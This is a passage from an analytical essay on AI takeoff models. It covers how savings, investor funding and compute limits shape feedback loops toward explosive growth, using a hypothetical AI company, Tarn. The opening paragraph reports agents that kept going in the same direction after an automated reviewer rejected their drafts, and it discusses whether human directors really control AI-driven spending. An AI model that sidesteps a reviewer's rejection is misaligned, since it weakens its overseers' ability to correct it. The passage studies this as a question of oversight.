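Refusals can be just as hard to interpret. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests, the automated reviewer repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts, but the agents mostly added caveats and continued in the same direction. The rejections changed little because the reviewer had no control over the budget. Counting approvals and refusals is therefore a poor way to measure control.

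To find out more, Tarn could slip a few bad proposals in among the treasurer's and see whether the directors catch them. If they don't, their approval gives little protection against mistakes, although they could still stop the spending if someone else warned them. Tarn could also tell the treasurer that the directors now accept purchases of up to $20 billion. If the treasurer then makes larger proposals, the old limit was holding it back.

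The directors can refuse a five-year lease until they sign it, but after that Tarn owes the rent even if they change their minds. They may also think that refusing would do the company too much harm. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to "close the loop", that is, to get AI to improve AI. A director who believes this will find it hard to turn down more compute, whether a person or an AI system proposes it.

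The directors' power to withhold approval is therefore a constraint as long as they can still stop the payment and would do so if they saw a good enough reason, even if they have approved every payment so far. But an unbroken run of approvals may mean that the directors contribute almost nothing to the financial work. If the treasurer makes the forecasts, chooses the lenders and drafts the contracts, Tarn could fairly say that AI does nearly all of that work, but not that AI controls the money.

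## The economic feedback loop in growth equations

Economists who model AI progress often replace the lenders, suppliers and directors behind a deal like Anthropic's with a single number, the savings rate, which is the share of income that goes into new capital such as buildings, machines and chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) use it in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, which models a whole economy in which AI helps with research. They call growth explosive when it is faster than exponential, meaning the growth rate keeps rising.

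### How reinvestment offsets diminishing returns

The simplest version of such a model has only one kind of research. It tracks ideas (*A*), output (*Y*) and capital (*K*). Without the finer details, it looks like this:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1 − α)

d*K*/d*t* = *sY* − δ*K*

(d*A*/d*t*) / *A* = *E* / *A*^β

In the top equation, output depends on ideas, capital and the number of workers, *L*. Raising capital by 1% raises output by α%. In the middle equation, capital grows by the saved share *s* of output and shrinks by the fraction δ that wears out each year. The bottom equation gives the growth rate of ideas, which rises with research effort, *E*, and falls as ideas accumulate. A large β means new ideas quickly get harder to find. Davidson and colleagues use 3.1 for technology in general, so research effort has to rise by about 3.1% for every 1% of progress to keep the growth rate constant.

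Suppose α is 0.4 and ideas improve by 1%. Output immediately rises by 1%. People save the same share of their larger income, so capital eventually rises by 1% too, which adds 0.4% to output. Saving from that extra income adds another 0.16%, and so on, until output and capital are both about 1.67% higher, which is 1/(1 − 0.4). If machines did all the research, research effort would also rise by 1.67%. That is 54% of the 3.1% needed, so reinvestment would offset a little over half of the growing difficulty. Without reinvestment, capital and research effort would not change, and the growth rate of ideas would fall by about 3.1% of its former level.

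Offsetting half of the difficulty isn't enough to accelerate growth. But AI can also improve software and chips, where the difficulty of making progress rises more slowly, and it can do some of the work of producing goods.

### What the savings rate stands for

The savings rate, *s*, reflects the decisions of everyone who might finance investment. Across a whole economy it can't exceed 100%, because every loan comes out of somebody's savings, but a single company can spend more than it earns. Tarn has $30 billion of sales and spends $40 billion on research compute, so its *s* is 133%. Holding *s* at 133% as Tarn grows assumes that investors add about 33 cents for every extra dollar of sales, whatever they think of the results.

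A constant savings rate, *s*, is a standard simplification in growth theory, and its level does not affect whether growth becomes explosive. If people saved half as much, the economy would have less capital, but a 1% improvement in ideas would still eventually raise capital by 1.67%. The savings rate therefore affects when an explosion happens, as the size of the budget did in Solomonoff's model. If *s* falls as the economy grows, however, capital rises by a smaller percentage than output, and reinvestment offsets less of the difficulty.

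*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) lets households choose how much to save, and they save more when the return is higher. In this model, accumulating data or capital alone produces only finite growth, but accumulating both produces runaway growth because both help machines take over more tasks. So runaway growth doesn't depend on a fixed savings rate. Households in such a model normally know what return to expect, but the lenders in the TPU deal had to judge whether Anthropic would still be paying its rent in five years.

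In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) separate reinvested profit from outside finance, which costs money to raise and can't exceed a fixed multiple of a company's existing capital. They show that under these limits, capital grows at most exponentially in the long run. Their proof also assumes that the highest possible profit depends on the amount of capital, with each extra unit adding less. This leaves out the possibility that better AI makes the same chips more and more profitable, which would have to happen for the economic feedback loop to accelerate.

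### The condition for explosive growth

The larger model that Davidson and colleagues build has a sector that produces goods and services (Y) and separate research sectors for software (S), hardware (H) and all other technology (A). Growth becomes explosive if

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

Each f is the fraction of a sector's tasks that AI does, and each β measures how quickly research in that sector gets harder. The factor 1 − α is the weight of labour in production, whether people or AI supply it.

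The AI workforce is all the work that AI can do on the world's chips, so it can grow through more chips, better chips or more efficient software. Each term is the further growth, in percent, that a 1% increase in the AI workforce eventually causes. If the terms add up to more than 1, every round of growth is larger than the one before.

| Sector | Term | How it enlarges the AI workforce | Value if AI does everything |
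|---|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | fY | More income buys more chips | 1 |
| Software research | fS/βS, with βS = 1 | The same chips do more work | 1 |
| Hardware research | fH/βH, with βH = 0.2 | Each dollar buys better chips | 5 |
| Other technology | fA/((1 − α)βA), with βA = 3.1 and 1 − α = 0.6 | A more productive economy buys more chips | 0.54 |

The terms for goods and for other technology represent the economic feedback loop. The goods term has no β because making more of the same product doesn't get harder the way research does. If AI did all the work of production, a 1% larger AI workforce could produce 1% more of everything, including chips. The sum would then equal 1 even with no automated research, which is enough for steady exponential growth but not for acceleration.

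If AI does the same share of the tasks in every sector, the sum is 7.54 times that share, so it passes 1 at about 13%. If AI does tasks only in software and hardware research, the multiplier is 6 and the threshold is about 17%. With software research alone, the sum reaches 1 but does not pass it, even when AI does all of the tasks.

These thresholds are low mostly because of hardware. A βH of 0.2 means that 1% more research effort eventually makes chips 5% better. If βH were 0.4, the threshold for automation in every sector would rise from 13% to 20%. Dropping both economic terms instead would raise it only to 17%, so the condition depends much more on whether chips keep improving than on whether income pays for more of them.

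Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and AI doing 5% of the tasks in the other sectors, the model reached a singularity within six years. At these levels of automation, the terms are 1 for software, 0.25 for hardware, 0.05 for goods and 0.03 for other technology, which add up to 1.33. The six-year result depends on that much automation, so it isn't a forecast of when a singularity will happen.

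The result depends heavily on the value for software. A βS of 1 means that each doubling of research effort doubles software efficiency once, which is within Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2 doublings. At the bottom of that range, full automation of software research would contribute only 0.5. The total would be 0.83, which is too low for explosive growth. AI would have to do about 8% of the tasks in the other sectors, instead of 5%, to raise the total to 1.

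Constant shares can also make automation look more powerful than it is. If AI does 90% of a research project a thousand times faster but people still do the rest, the project takes at least a tenth of the original time. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

### The strength of the software loop

Cunningham and colleagues start from a single developer's research instead of a whole economy. They ask whether acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that it continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the stronger claim that capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

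To find the strength of a loop, they multiply the elasticities along it. Their measure of capabilities is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A point on it is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. The software loop then has three parts:

- **Better algorithms raise capabilities.** The elasticity is about 6.5 on their scale. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms, or the amount of training compute, adds about 4.5 points.
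- **More capable AI adds to research effort.** This is the most uncertain part.
- **More research effort improves the algorithms.** Both have roughly tripled each year, so the elasticity is about 1.

Progress therefore accelerates only if each capability point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Over 4.5 points, gains of 15% per point compound to almost a doubling. If doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles research effort, progress can keep its pace even though new improvements are harder to find.

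Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9% per point. The software loop is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6.

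In a note on METR's website, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and a first draft. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and they cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would halve the software loop to about 0.3. But they also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, instead of three times. With that figure and the fourfold gain, the loop would be about 1.2, and software progress would already be accelerating by itself.

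### Adding income

With economic feedback loops, Cunningham and colleagues get a condition with three parts:

software loop + training loop + research compute loop > 1

In the training loop, better AI brings in more income, which pays for more training compute and data, and these make AI better. The loop's strength is the elasticity of income to capabilities multiplied by the combined elasticity of capabilities to training compute and data. In the research compute loop, income pays for experiments and research agents, which improve the algorithms.

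The training loop can run without automated research. Tarn could keep the same human researchers and the same algorithms, train a larger model each year, sell it for more and spend the extra money on an even larger one. If training compute raised revenue strongly enough, this alone would produce self-sustaining acceleration. An observer who saw Tarn's models improve faster every year could easily conclude, wrongly, that AI had taken over the research.

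The condition again assumes a constant savings rate, meaning that spending on compute rises in proportion to income. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated only the software loop and did not estimate the economic parts, mainly for simplicity and because the larger economic loops will be slower.

Their figures still make it possible to ask how much income would be enough, though the calculation that follows is not theirs. Take the software loop as 0.6, leave out data and the research compute loop, and let *e* be the proportion by which one capability point raises revenue. The sum reaches 1 when

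0.6 + 6.5*e* = 1

so *e* is 0.4/6.5, or about 6%. In terms of compute, 10% more training compute would have to raise revenue by about 4%. The requirement changes a great deal with the strength of the software loop:

| Software loop | Gain in revenue needed per capability point |
|---|---|
| 0 (no automated research) | 15% |
| 0.3 (engineers twice as productive) | 11% |
| 0.6 (engineers four times as productive) | 6% |
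| 1.2 (the same, with tenfold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency) | None |

Including the research compute loop lowers the requirement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the other two thirds of research spending went to compute, and a company divided its money efficiently, 1% more research compute would add about 0.67% to research effort. The second economic loop would then be about two thirds as strong as the first, and a gain of just under 4% per point would be enough.

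### Why revenue growth doesn't settle it

Anthropic's revenue has grown by much more than 6% per point. It was about thirty times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2025, roughly the period in which its models gained those 16 points, which works out at 24% per point. If better models had caused all of that growth, the training loop would be well above 1, and AI progress would be accelerating through sales alone.

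But *e* is the effect of better models with everything else held fixed, and very little else stayed fixed at Anthropic. It spent several times as much on compute, so it could serve far more customers. Many businesses were only beginning to use abilities that earlier models already had. The company probably also took customers from rivals, which it could not have done if every developer's models had improved by the same amount. Revenue and investors' money also paid for the better models, so some of the causation runs the other way.

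A small change in such assumptions can reverse the conclusion. Suppose Tarn releases a model that is two points better and its revenue rises by 20%, or about 9.5% per point, which is well above 6%. If Tarn also opened a data centre that would have raised revenue by 10% even with the old model, the better model raised revenue by only about 9%, or 4.4% per point, which is below 6%.

The data centre is part of another loop, in which income pays for chips that serve customers and bring in more income. Cunningham and colleagues' condition has no separate term for this loop. The loop can make a company grow quickly without improving its models, although the money may later pay for research.

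For a whole economy, the evidence suggests a much smaller number. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, who expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8% on average over three years. Even if models gained only another 16 points in that time, this would be 0.05% per point. The executives may be too pessimistic, but the true figure would have to be more than a hundred times higher to reach what the calculation requires. A company can have a strong economic feedback loop long before the economy around it does, because it can grow, up to a limit, by taking a larger share of existing spending.

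Cunningham and colleagues also suggest reading income as all the money an AI company can raise, from investors as well as customers. The relevant number is then how much more of this money a better model attracts. It could be much higher than the effect on sales alone, since investors may respond to a striking benchmark result before the model earns anything. They would like to know how the cost of raising money responds to better capabilities, but they have no credible estimates. Unlike sales, investors' money can also disappear while the models are still improving.

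### Loops that take years

Neither condition includes the time a loop takes to complete, so an economic loop that takes two years adds to the sum in the same way as a software loop that takes two weeks. The slowness of economic loops is therefore a good reason to leave them out of a calculation about the next few months, but not out of one about the next decade.

Delay also affects how explosive growth can become. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) criticises equations of this kind for treating feedback as continuous, when in practice somebody has to design a chip, build a data centre or train a model before the next round can start. It argues that if every round takes some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. Capabilities can then grow faster than exponentially, but they can't go to infinity by a given date. For that, the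 length of the rounds would have to approach zero quickly enough.

The paper illustrates this with an idea from Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers run on the chips they are improving. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one year because the researchers now work twice as fast, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings occur within four years. But if building a new generation of chips always takes at least six months, the doublings stop getting faster after three and a half years. From then on, chip speed doubles every six months, which is still extremely fast but is ordinary exponential growth.

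For now, even the fastest round of an economic loop is slow. Amodei estimates that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two, which would allow three to six rounds in the six years of Davidson and colleagues' simulation. Software contributes exactly 1 in that simulation, so growth becomes explosive only if hardware or income also contributes, and both involve making and installing chips. The singularity within six years is probably best read as very rapid growth until something outside the model, such as construction time, limits it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity.

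This criticism is weaker against self-sustaining acceleration, which requires only that growth speeds up. That could happen even with a fixed delay, if each round multiplied capabilities by more than the last. A company would then see large jumps a year or two apart, and an observer who had seen only two or three would struggle to tell acceleration from one generation of models that happened to turn out well.

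### Fixed chips, a fixed budget or reinvested income

People often say they are "holding compute constant" without saying whether they mean the chips or the money. A company with fixed chips keeps the machines it has, while one with a fixed yearly budget can replace old chips with better ones or rent more compute when prices fall. If rents dropped by a quarter, Tarn's $40 billion would pay for a third more research compute. The economic feedback loop operates only when the budget rises with income.

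These cases keep different terms of Davidson and colleagues' condition. The sums below use their values, with software research fully automated and 5% automation elsewhere, but the comparison is not in their paper.

| | Fixed chips | Fixed yearly budget | Reinvested income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software loop | Works | Works | Works |
| Hardware loop | Stops | Works as new chips replace old ones | Works |
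| Economic loop | Stops | Stops | Works |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.33 |

If the number of chips is fixed, further progress depends on software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that one leading developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs. Such companies now employ thousands. A workforce that large would bring a large jump in progress but not necessarily continued acceleration, and the same paper warns that a shortage of compute for experiments could slow progress down. According to Whitfill and Wu, an explosion in this case requires that extra research labour can replace compute fairly easily and that AI improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. If a million researchers have to share the same chips to test their ideas,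 the software term falls as their number grows, even if it started high.

A fixed yearly budget adds the hardware loop, which makes the largest difference in the table. Solomonoff modelled this case. The hardware loop is slower than it appears in the table, because a company that replaces its chips every five years needs that long to benefit fully from a better design.

It also matters where the better chips come from. In Davidson and colleagues' economy, AI helps design them, so they are part of the feedback loop. If Tarn's AI does no chip research, cheaper compute comes from outside the loop. It may still speed up Tarn's progress, but this would not count as self-sustaining acceleration under Cunningham and colleagues' definition.

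Every loop operates when a company reinvests its income, but few companies fit this case exactly, because outside finance need not rise and fall with sales. Tarn pays for a quarter of its research compute from sales. If investors give it $30 billion a year regardless of sales, and its costs grow in step with sales, a 1% rise in sales adds 1% to the $10 billion left after costs, and so only 0.25% to its research budget. In Cunningham and colleagues' condition, this reduces the training loop to a quarter of its strength and raises the revenue gain needed per capability point from 6% to about 25%.

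If investors instead increase their $30 billion in proportion to sales, the requirement stays at 6%. If they increase it faster than sales, the requirement falls below 6%. So the self-funded share gives the weight of the revenue loop only when investors don't react to sales. When they do, the loop's strength depends as much on them as on the AI.

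## How takeoff models represent investors, and what happens when funding slows

A takeoff model needs a rule for how much people spend on compute each year. Modellers have held compute fixed, set a spending path in advance, let an all-knowing planner choose the spending, or written it into a story. They differ over how investors behave, and so over what happens to AI progress if funding stops growing.

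### Holding compute fixed

Eth and Davidson's report for Forethought uses the simplest rule: the stock of chips stays fixed from the point when AI takes over the research. A modeller can then test whether software alone could cause acceleration without making assumptions about lenders or chip factories. Eth and Davidson say that in reality chips will probably keep improving and multiplying, which makes an explosion more likely than their calculation suggests. If progress accelerates with a fixed stock of chips, it should also accelerate when compute is growing.

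The rule is less cautious about a fall in funding, because someone has to keep paying for the present chips. A modeller who wants a worst case should rerun the model with fewer chips.

Assuming fixed compute is reasonable for a claim about the next year or less, but much stranger for one about the next five years. It implies that investors who have been paying for several times more compute each year suddenly stop funding that growth, just when AI has learned to do all the research.

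### A spending path with a bend in it

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) describes a model in which spending follows a preset path that steepens once, when AI can automate 6% of the economy's cognitive tasks. At that point, governments, militaries and technology companies "wake up" to what AI could earn and start buying compute about as fast as the world can make it.

After the bend, Davidson guessed, the world's real spending on chips would grow by about 25% a year, and the share of the world's compute used for the largest training run would roughly double each year. Together, these would raise spending on the largest run about 2.6-fold a year. Davidson put the realistic maximum share at about a tenth of all compute. If the share has room to rise tenfold, this fast growth lasts about three years, and then spending on the largest run grows by only about 25% a year.

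Davidson based the 25% on the growth of the chip manufacturer TSMC and of munitions production in the Second World War, and on the time needed to build a chip factory. He called his figures "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". They have held up fairly well so far. His plausible range works out at roughly 11% to 49% a year, and TrendForce's forecast of 36% more AI servers in 2027 falls inside it. The comparison is loose, because the number of AI servers can also grow when factories shift capacity from other chips.

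According to Open Philanthropy, which published the work, the model's median takeoff takes three years to go from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Rising investment by people and AI's own contribution to research both drive this result.

A modeller can base a preset investment path on what factories can supply and change it easily, but the model then leaves out investors' decisions. Davidson considers this a significant weakness, because AI companies might fail to capture the value they create and then be unable to raise money for much larger training runs. The acceleration in spending that the path assumes has also already happened. When Davidson wrote, the market for AI chips was worth perhaps $20 billion a year, and nine cloud companies alone now expect to spend almost fifty times that on capital expenditure. A modeller who starts from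 today's spending and adds another acceleration needs some evidence that investors have yet to recognise AI's potential.

### A planner who spends the world's income

Epoch AI wanted a model in which spending responds to what AI is expected to earn. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), puts the whole world economy under a benevolent planner, who chooses investment so as to maximise people's welfare over all future years:

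maximise ∫ e^(−(*d* − *n*)*t*) × (*c*^(1 − η) − 1)/(1 − η) d*t*

Here *c* is consumption per person, *d* measures how much people discount the future, *n* is population growth, and η determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Each year the planner faces a budget:

total consumption + *I*_Q + *I*_H + *I*_S + *I*_K ≤ *Y*

The *I* terms are investment in compute, hardware research, software research and all other capital, and *Y* is world output. So investment in compute can be a large share of world output but can't exceed it.

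Buying compute in a hurry costs extra. If the planner adds new compute equal to a fraction *x* of the existing stock *Q* in a year, the bill is

*I*_Q = (*Q* / (χ*aH*)) × ((1 + *ax*)^χ − 1)

where *H* is the compute that a dollar would buy without the rush, and *a* and χ set the penalty for haste. The paper considers values of χ above 2. Take χ = 3 and *a* = 1 as an example. Adding 10% to the stock costs about 10% more than the normal price. Adding as much compute as already exists costs 2.3 times the normal price, and adding three times as much costs seven times the normal price. About 30% of the stock also wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

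Even with these frictions, the planner invests heavily. Epoch AI's announcement of its *GATE* model (2025) reports that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about fifty times the level at the time. The planner spends most of the money before AI has produced much, because it knows what automation will eventually be worth. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the optimal investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion, about sixty times what the Congressional Research Service says a group of large companies spent on AI infrastructure that year.

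Potlogea and Ho tried to bring the model's investment closer to actual levels by making the planner more like real investors. In one variant, the planner sees only a tenth of the benefit of research spending, as a company might if its rivals copied its discoveries. This barely changed the first year's investment. In another, the planner also thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. With both changes, AI investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above actual spending. They aren't sure why, but suggest that the world may be investing too little or that investors may have noticed something the model gets wrong.

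There is some reason to distrust the model. Its default run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. The uncertainty they added is also odd. The planner's theories all agree until automation reaches 30%, when the pessimistic one is proved wrong and the uncertainty disappears. Full automation is possible in every run, so the planner can be too pessimistic but never too optimistic. The model therefore can't produce a boom in which investors lose money because AI disappoints.

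The case for modeling investment with a planner is that spending responds to returns and stays within a budget. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, notes that if markets are sufficiently complete, a planner would make the same choices as a market, except for the effects of research spillovers. But he points out that companies in a winner-take-all race might invest too much. GATE has no competing companies or interest rates, so it can't represent lenders who want higher interest on unguaranteed debt. It is more useful for asking how much investment AI could justify than for predicting how much AI will receive.

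### Revenue and spending in a scenario

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, is a story about an invented company, OpenBrain, that has already spent $100 billion on data centres by late 2025 and keeps expanding as its AI takes over more of its research. The authors chose how much OpenBrain earns and spends at each stage rather than calculating the amounts from an equation, and they supported the story with separate forecasts of compute.

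A scenario's dated dollar figures are easier to compare with company accounts than a planner's discount rate is. A scenario can also include a nervous board, a government contract or a lender who backs out. The risk is that the writer assumes money will arrive whenever the plot requires it. Readers can check for this by calculating OpenBrain's self-funded share at each date and asking who would plausibly have supplied the rest.

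The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, released a quantitative model in December 2025. Compute and the number of human researchers follow preset paths, and the model calculates how much AI speeds up the research. The AI's earnings don't buy more compute. In this respect the model is closer to Davidson's than to one in which revenue pays for growth, except that users can replace the preset paths with their own. This makes it easy to test a funding slowdown, but users have to decide when investors would reduce funding.

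### Which feedback loops need new money

How much a spending rule matters depends on which feedback loop drives AI progress, because the money a loop needs depends on what it has to build. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three loops. In the software loop, AI writes better AI software. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which existing factories can then make. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips.

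| Loop | Time for one turn | New investment needed | Chance that it accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model, less for later refinements | None, as long as someone keeps paying for the present chips | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | Changes to factories, and purchases of the new chips | About 65% |
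| Chip production | Years to build a factory | Factories, power supplies, robots and mines | About 80% |

The times and the very rough probabilities are from Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill. They base the delay in the chip technology loop partly on Nvidia's AI chip revenue, which had been doubling about every twelve months. At that pace, it takes roughly a year to make as many chips as already exist.

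The loops most likely to accelerate also need the most money. Twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots, whereas doubling software research may not double the quality of the software. If the software loop is too weak to accelerate, the same estimate gives about a 90% chance that all three loops together still would. Progress would then start at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speed up as factories multiplied. These probabilities leave out human obstacles such as regulation, and a refusal to invest would be another. A funding stop in the first few years could prevent this kind of explosion.

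Slow funding would have much less effect on a software explosion that takes a few months. The AI systems produced by the explosion might even shorten the other delays, for instance by finding quicker ways to build factories, before the next large funding round.

### When compute grows more slowly

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how AI capability would progress if spending kept growing, but more slowly. They measured capability by METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half of the time. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew exponentially.

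In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. Slower growth in compute therefore limits the size of training runs and slows the discovery of better algorithms. Because compute and the time horizon both grew steadily over the period, the model implies that their percentage growth rates are proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

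They checked part of this with two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms and differ mainly in training compute. The time horizon rose fairly regularly with compute across about four orders of magnitude, lengthening by about 37% with each doubling, though the largest models did slightly worse than this pattern predicts. The check supports the link between training compute and capability, but it doesn't test whether research slows when experiments slow. Compute kept growing throughout the period they studied, so the forecast of a slowdown comes from theory.

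The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in September 2025, in which compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. With this slowdown, an agent that completes one-month tasks half of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. These delays are more useful than the dates, which depend on plans that are now more than a year old.

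Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower pace. If the time horizon doubles every seven months but the pace halves after five doublings, the sixth doubling comes seven months late and the tenth comes 35 months late. The delays also grow if larger models gain less from each doubling of compute, as the Llama and Qwen results tentatively suggest. In a version of the forecast that allows for this, AI can do one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

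### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

The forecast assumes that extra researchers, human or artificial, can't compensate for missing compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software explosion. Whitfill and Wu's earlier study of four AI companies shows how uncertain the assumption is. Their first fit to the data suggested that labour easily replaces compute. A second fit to the same data, which allowed for the possibility that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, suggested that labour can hardly replace compute at all.

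An appendix to the slowdown paper considers an intermediate case, using an estimate by Ho and Whitfill for OpenAI that gives labour about two thirds of the weight in algorithmic research and experimental compute one third. If compute growth halves while OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, growth in the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff was growing slowly compared with compute, and because researchers can't directly replace the compute used in the final training run.

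AI could make research labour grow much faster than 1.6-fold a year. By the same formula, if compute had been growing fourfold a year and then stopped growing, research labour would need to grow about 28-fold every year to keep the time horizon on its old path. A company might manage that once, in the year when AI agents take over most of the work. Repeating it on the same chips would require the agents to become far more efficient or far better at research each year.

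The evidence doesn't settle how well labour can replace compute, so a modeller should probably run both the easy and hard substitution cases. A result that appears only with easy substitution depends on a number that nobody has measured well.

### Two years without growth

Suppose AI agents do all of Tarn's research. Each year, its research compute has been quadrupling and its algorithms have been getting three times as efficient, so its "effective compute", the product of the two, has been growing twelvefold. Investors then decide that $40 billion a year is enough, and the research budget stays there for two years. The price of compute doesn't change.

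Assume also that research effort must double every time efficiency doubles to keep up the pace of improvement. If only experiments count as research effort, effort stays constant, and efficiency rises each year by about 1.1 times its starting level. If agents can replace experiments, better algorithms let the same chips run more agents, so effort grows with efficiency and efficiency keeps tripling.

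| | Algorithmic efficiency after two years | Effective compute after two years | Equivalent on the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing | 9 times | 144 times | 24 months |
| Frozen, agents replace experiments easily | 9 times | 9 times | 10.6 months |
| Frozen, agents have two thirds of the weight | 5.2 times | 5.2 times | 8 months |
| Frozen, agents can't replace experiments | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 5.6 months |

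Even with easy substitution, Tarn makes less than half the progress it expected, because better algorithms don't make up for the larger training runs it couldn't afford. This may understate the loss, since the missing chips could also have run more agents. On the other hand, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite a central estimate that each doubling of effort produces 1.2 doublings of efficiency. At that rate, algorithms would improve about fifteenfold and progress would be speeding up by the end of the freeze.

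The cases differ more after investors return, assuming spending starts quadrupling again. If agents can replace experiments, Tarn stays about 13 months behind the old trend. If they can't, the delay keeps growing until it approaches the full two years, because the discoveries Tarn made during the freeze soon matter little compared with those from much larger experiments, which the freeze delayed by two years.

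Falling chip prices would help only a little. Davidson's 2023 report estimated that the compute a dollar buys had been doubling about every three years. At that rate, $40 billion would buy 1.6 times as much compute after two years, compared with the sixteenfold increase Tarn had been expecting.

Tarn's finances could improve during the freeze. If sales keep doubling, along with the costs of serving customers and running the business, the money left over rises from $10 billion to $20 billion and then to $40 billion. By the end of the freeze, sales would pay for the whole research budget, and Tarn could start expanding it without investors. But customers would be choosing between Tarn's slowly improving models and those of rivals whose investors had kept funding them. Sales are most likely to keep doubling if agents can easily replace experiments, and in that case Tarn would also have the least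 need for investors' money.

### Where models of investors go wrong

Modellers often make the mistake of giving investors knowledge that only the modeller has. GATE's planner pays for chips years before they earn anything because automation is certain to succeed in the model, but real lenders have no such assurance. A more realistic rule would make spending respond, after a delay, to things investors can see, such as revenue, orders and demonstrations. Wachter and Wachter instead use actual investment to infer how much growth investors expect from AI. This avoids assuming perfect foresight, though investors' beliefs could still be wrong.

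Another error is to let spending grow past what lenders or the economy can supply. TrendForce expects the nine cloud companies' capital expenditure to double in 2026. If it kept doubling every year, it would pass $15 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of world output. The world might choose to spend that much on AI, as the planner in GATE does, but a modeller who only extrapolates the trend hasn't checked whether it would. Davidson capped spending, though his draft puts the cap at 10% of world output in one place and 30% in another. A single company reaches its limit much sooner. If Tarn quadrupled its research budget each year for three years and investors still supplied three quarters of it, they would have to put in $1.9 trillion in the third year.

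Modellers can also easily count rising investment twice. Suppose Tarn's research budget has been doubling each year because better models brought in more customers and investors. A modeller extends that trend, then adds an economic feedback loop in which better models double the budget again. The projected budget now quadruples every year, reaching $2.56 trillion after three years instead of $320 billion. The extra $2.24 trillion comes from counting the effect of better models twice.

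To avoid counting the same money twice, a modeller can generate all the growth from either the trend or the loop. The model can include both if the trend covers only the growth in spending that would have happened without better AI. Davidson did something like this for chip research. His spending forecast covers people and equipment but excludes the value of AI's own work, which he models separately. Modellers can check for double counting by running the model from 2020. If it produces far more investment by 2025 than investors actually made, it may be counting some of their money twice.

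## Checking published claims for their funding assumptions

People who predict that AI will soon build its own successor rarely say who will pay for the chips. A reader can often work out what they assume about funding by asking which tasks the prediction covers, how much compute those tasks need, who supplies the money, when the prediction should come true and what would count against it.

### A successor, "given enough compute"

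Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark, describes how much of Anthropic's work its models already do. Favaro and Clark write that, "given enough compute", the trend points to an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without people. They give no date and don't say how much compute would be enough. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic, then worth almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public, so investors were an obvious source of money for the compute.

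The condition makes the prediction hard to refute, because if no such system appears, a defender can always reply that there wasn't enough compute. One of the essay's examples is much easier to check because it has a task, a budget and a comparison. In April 2026, Anthropic's agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own score and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, using 800 hours of agents' time and about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. However, people chose the problem and the scoring for the agents, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

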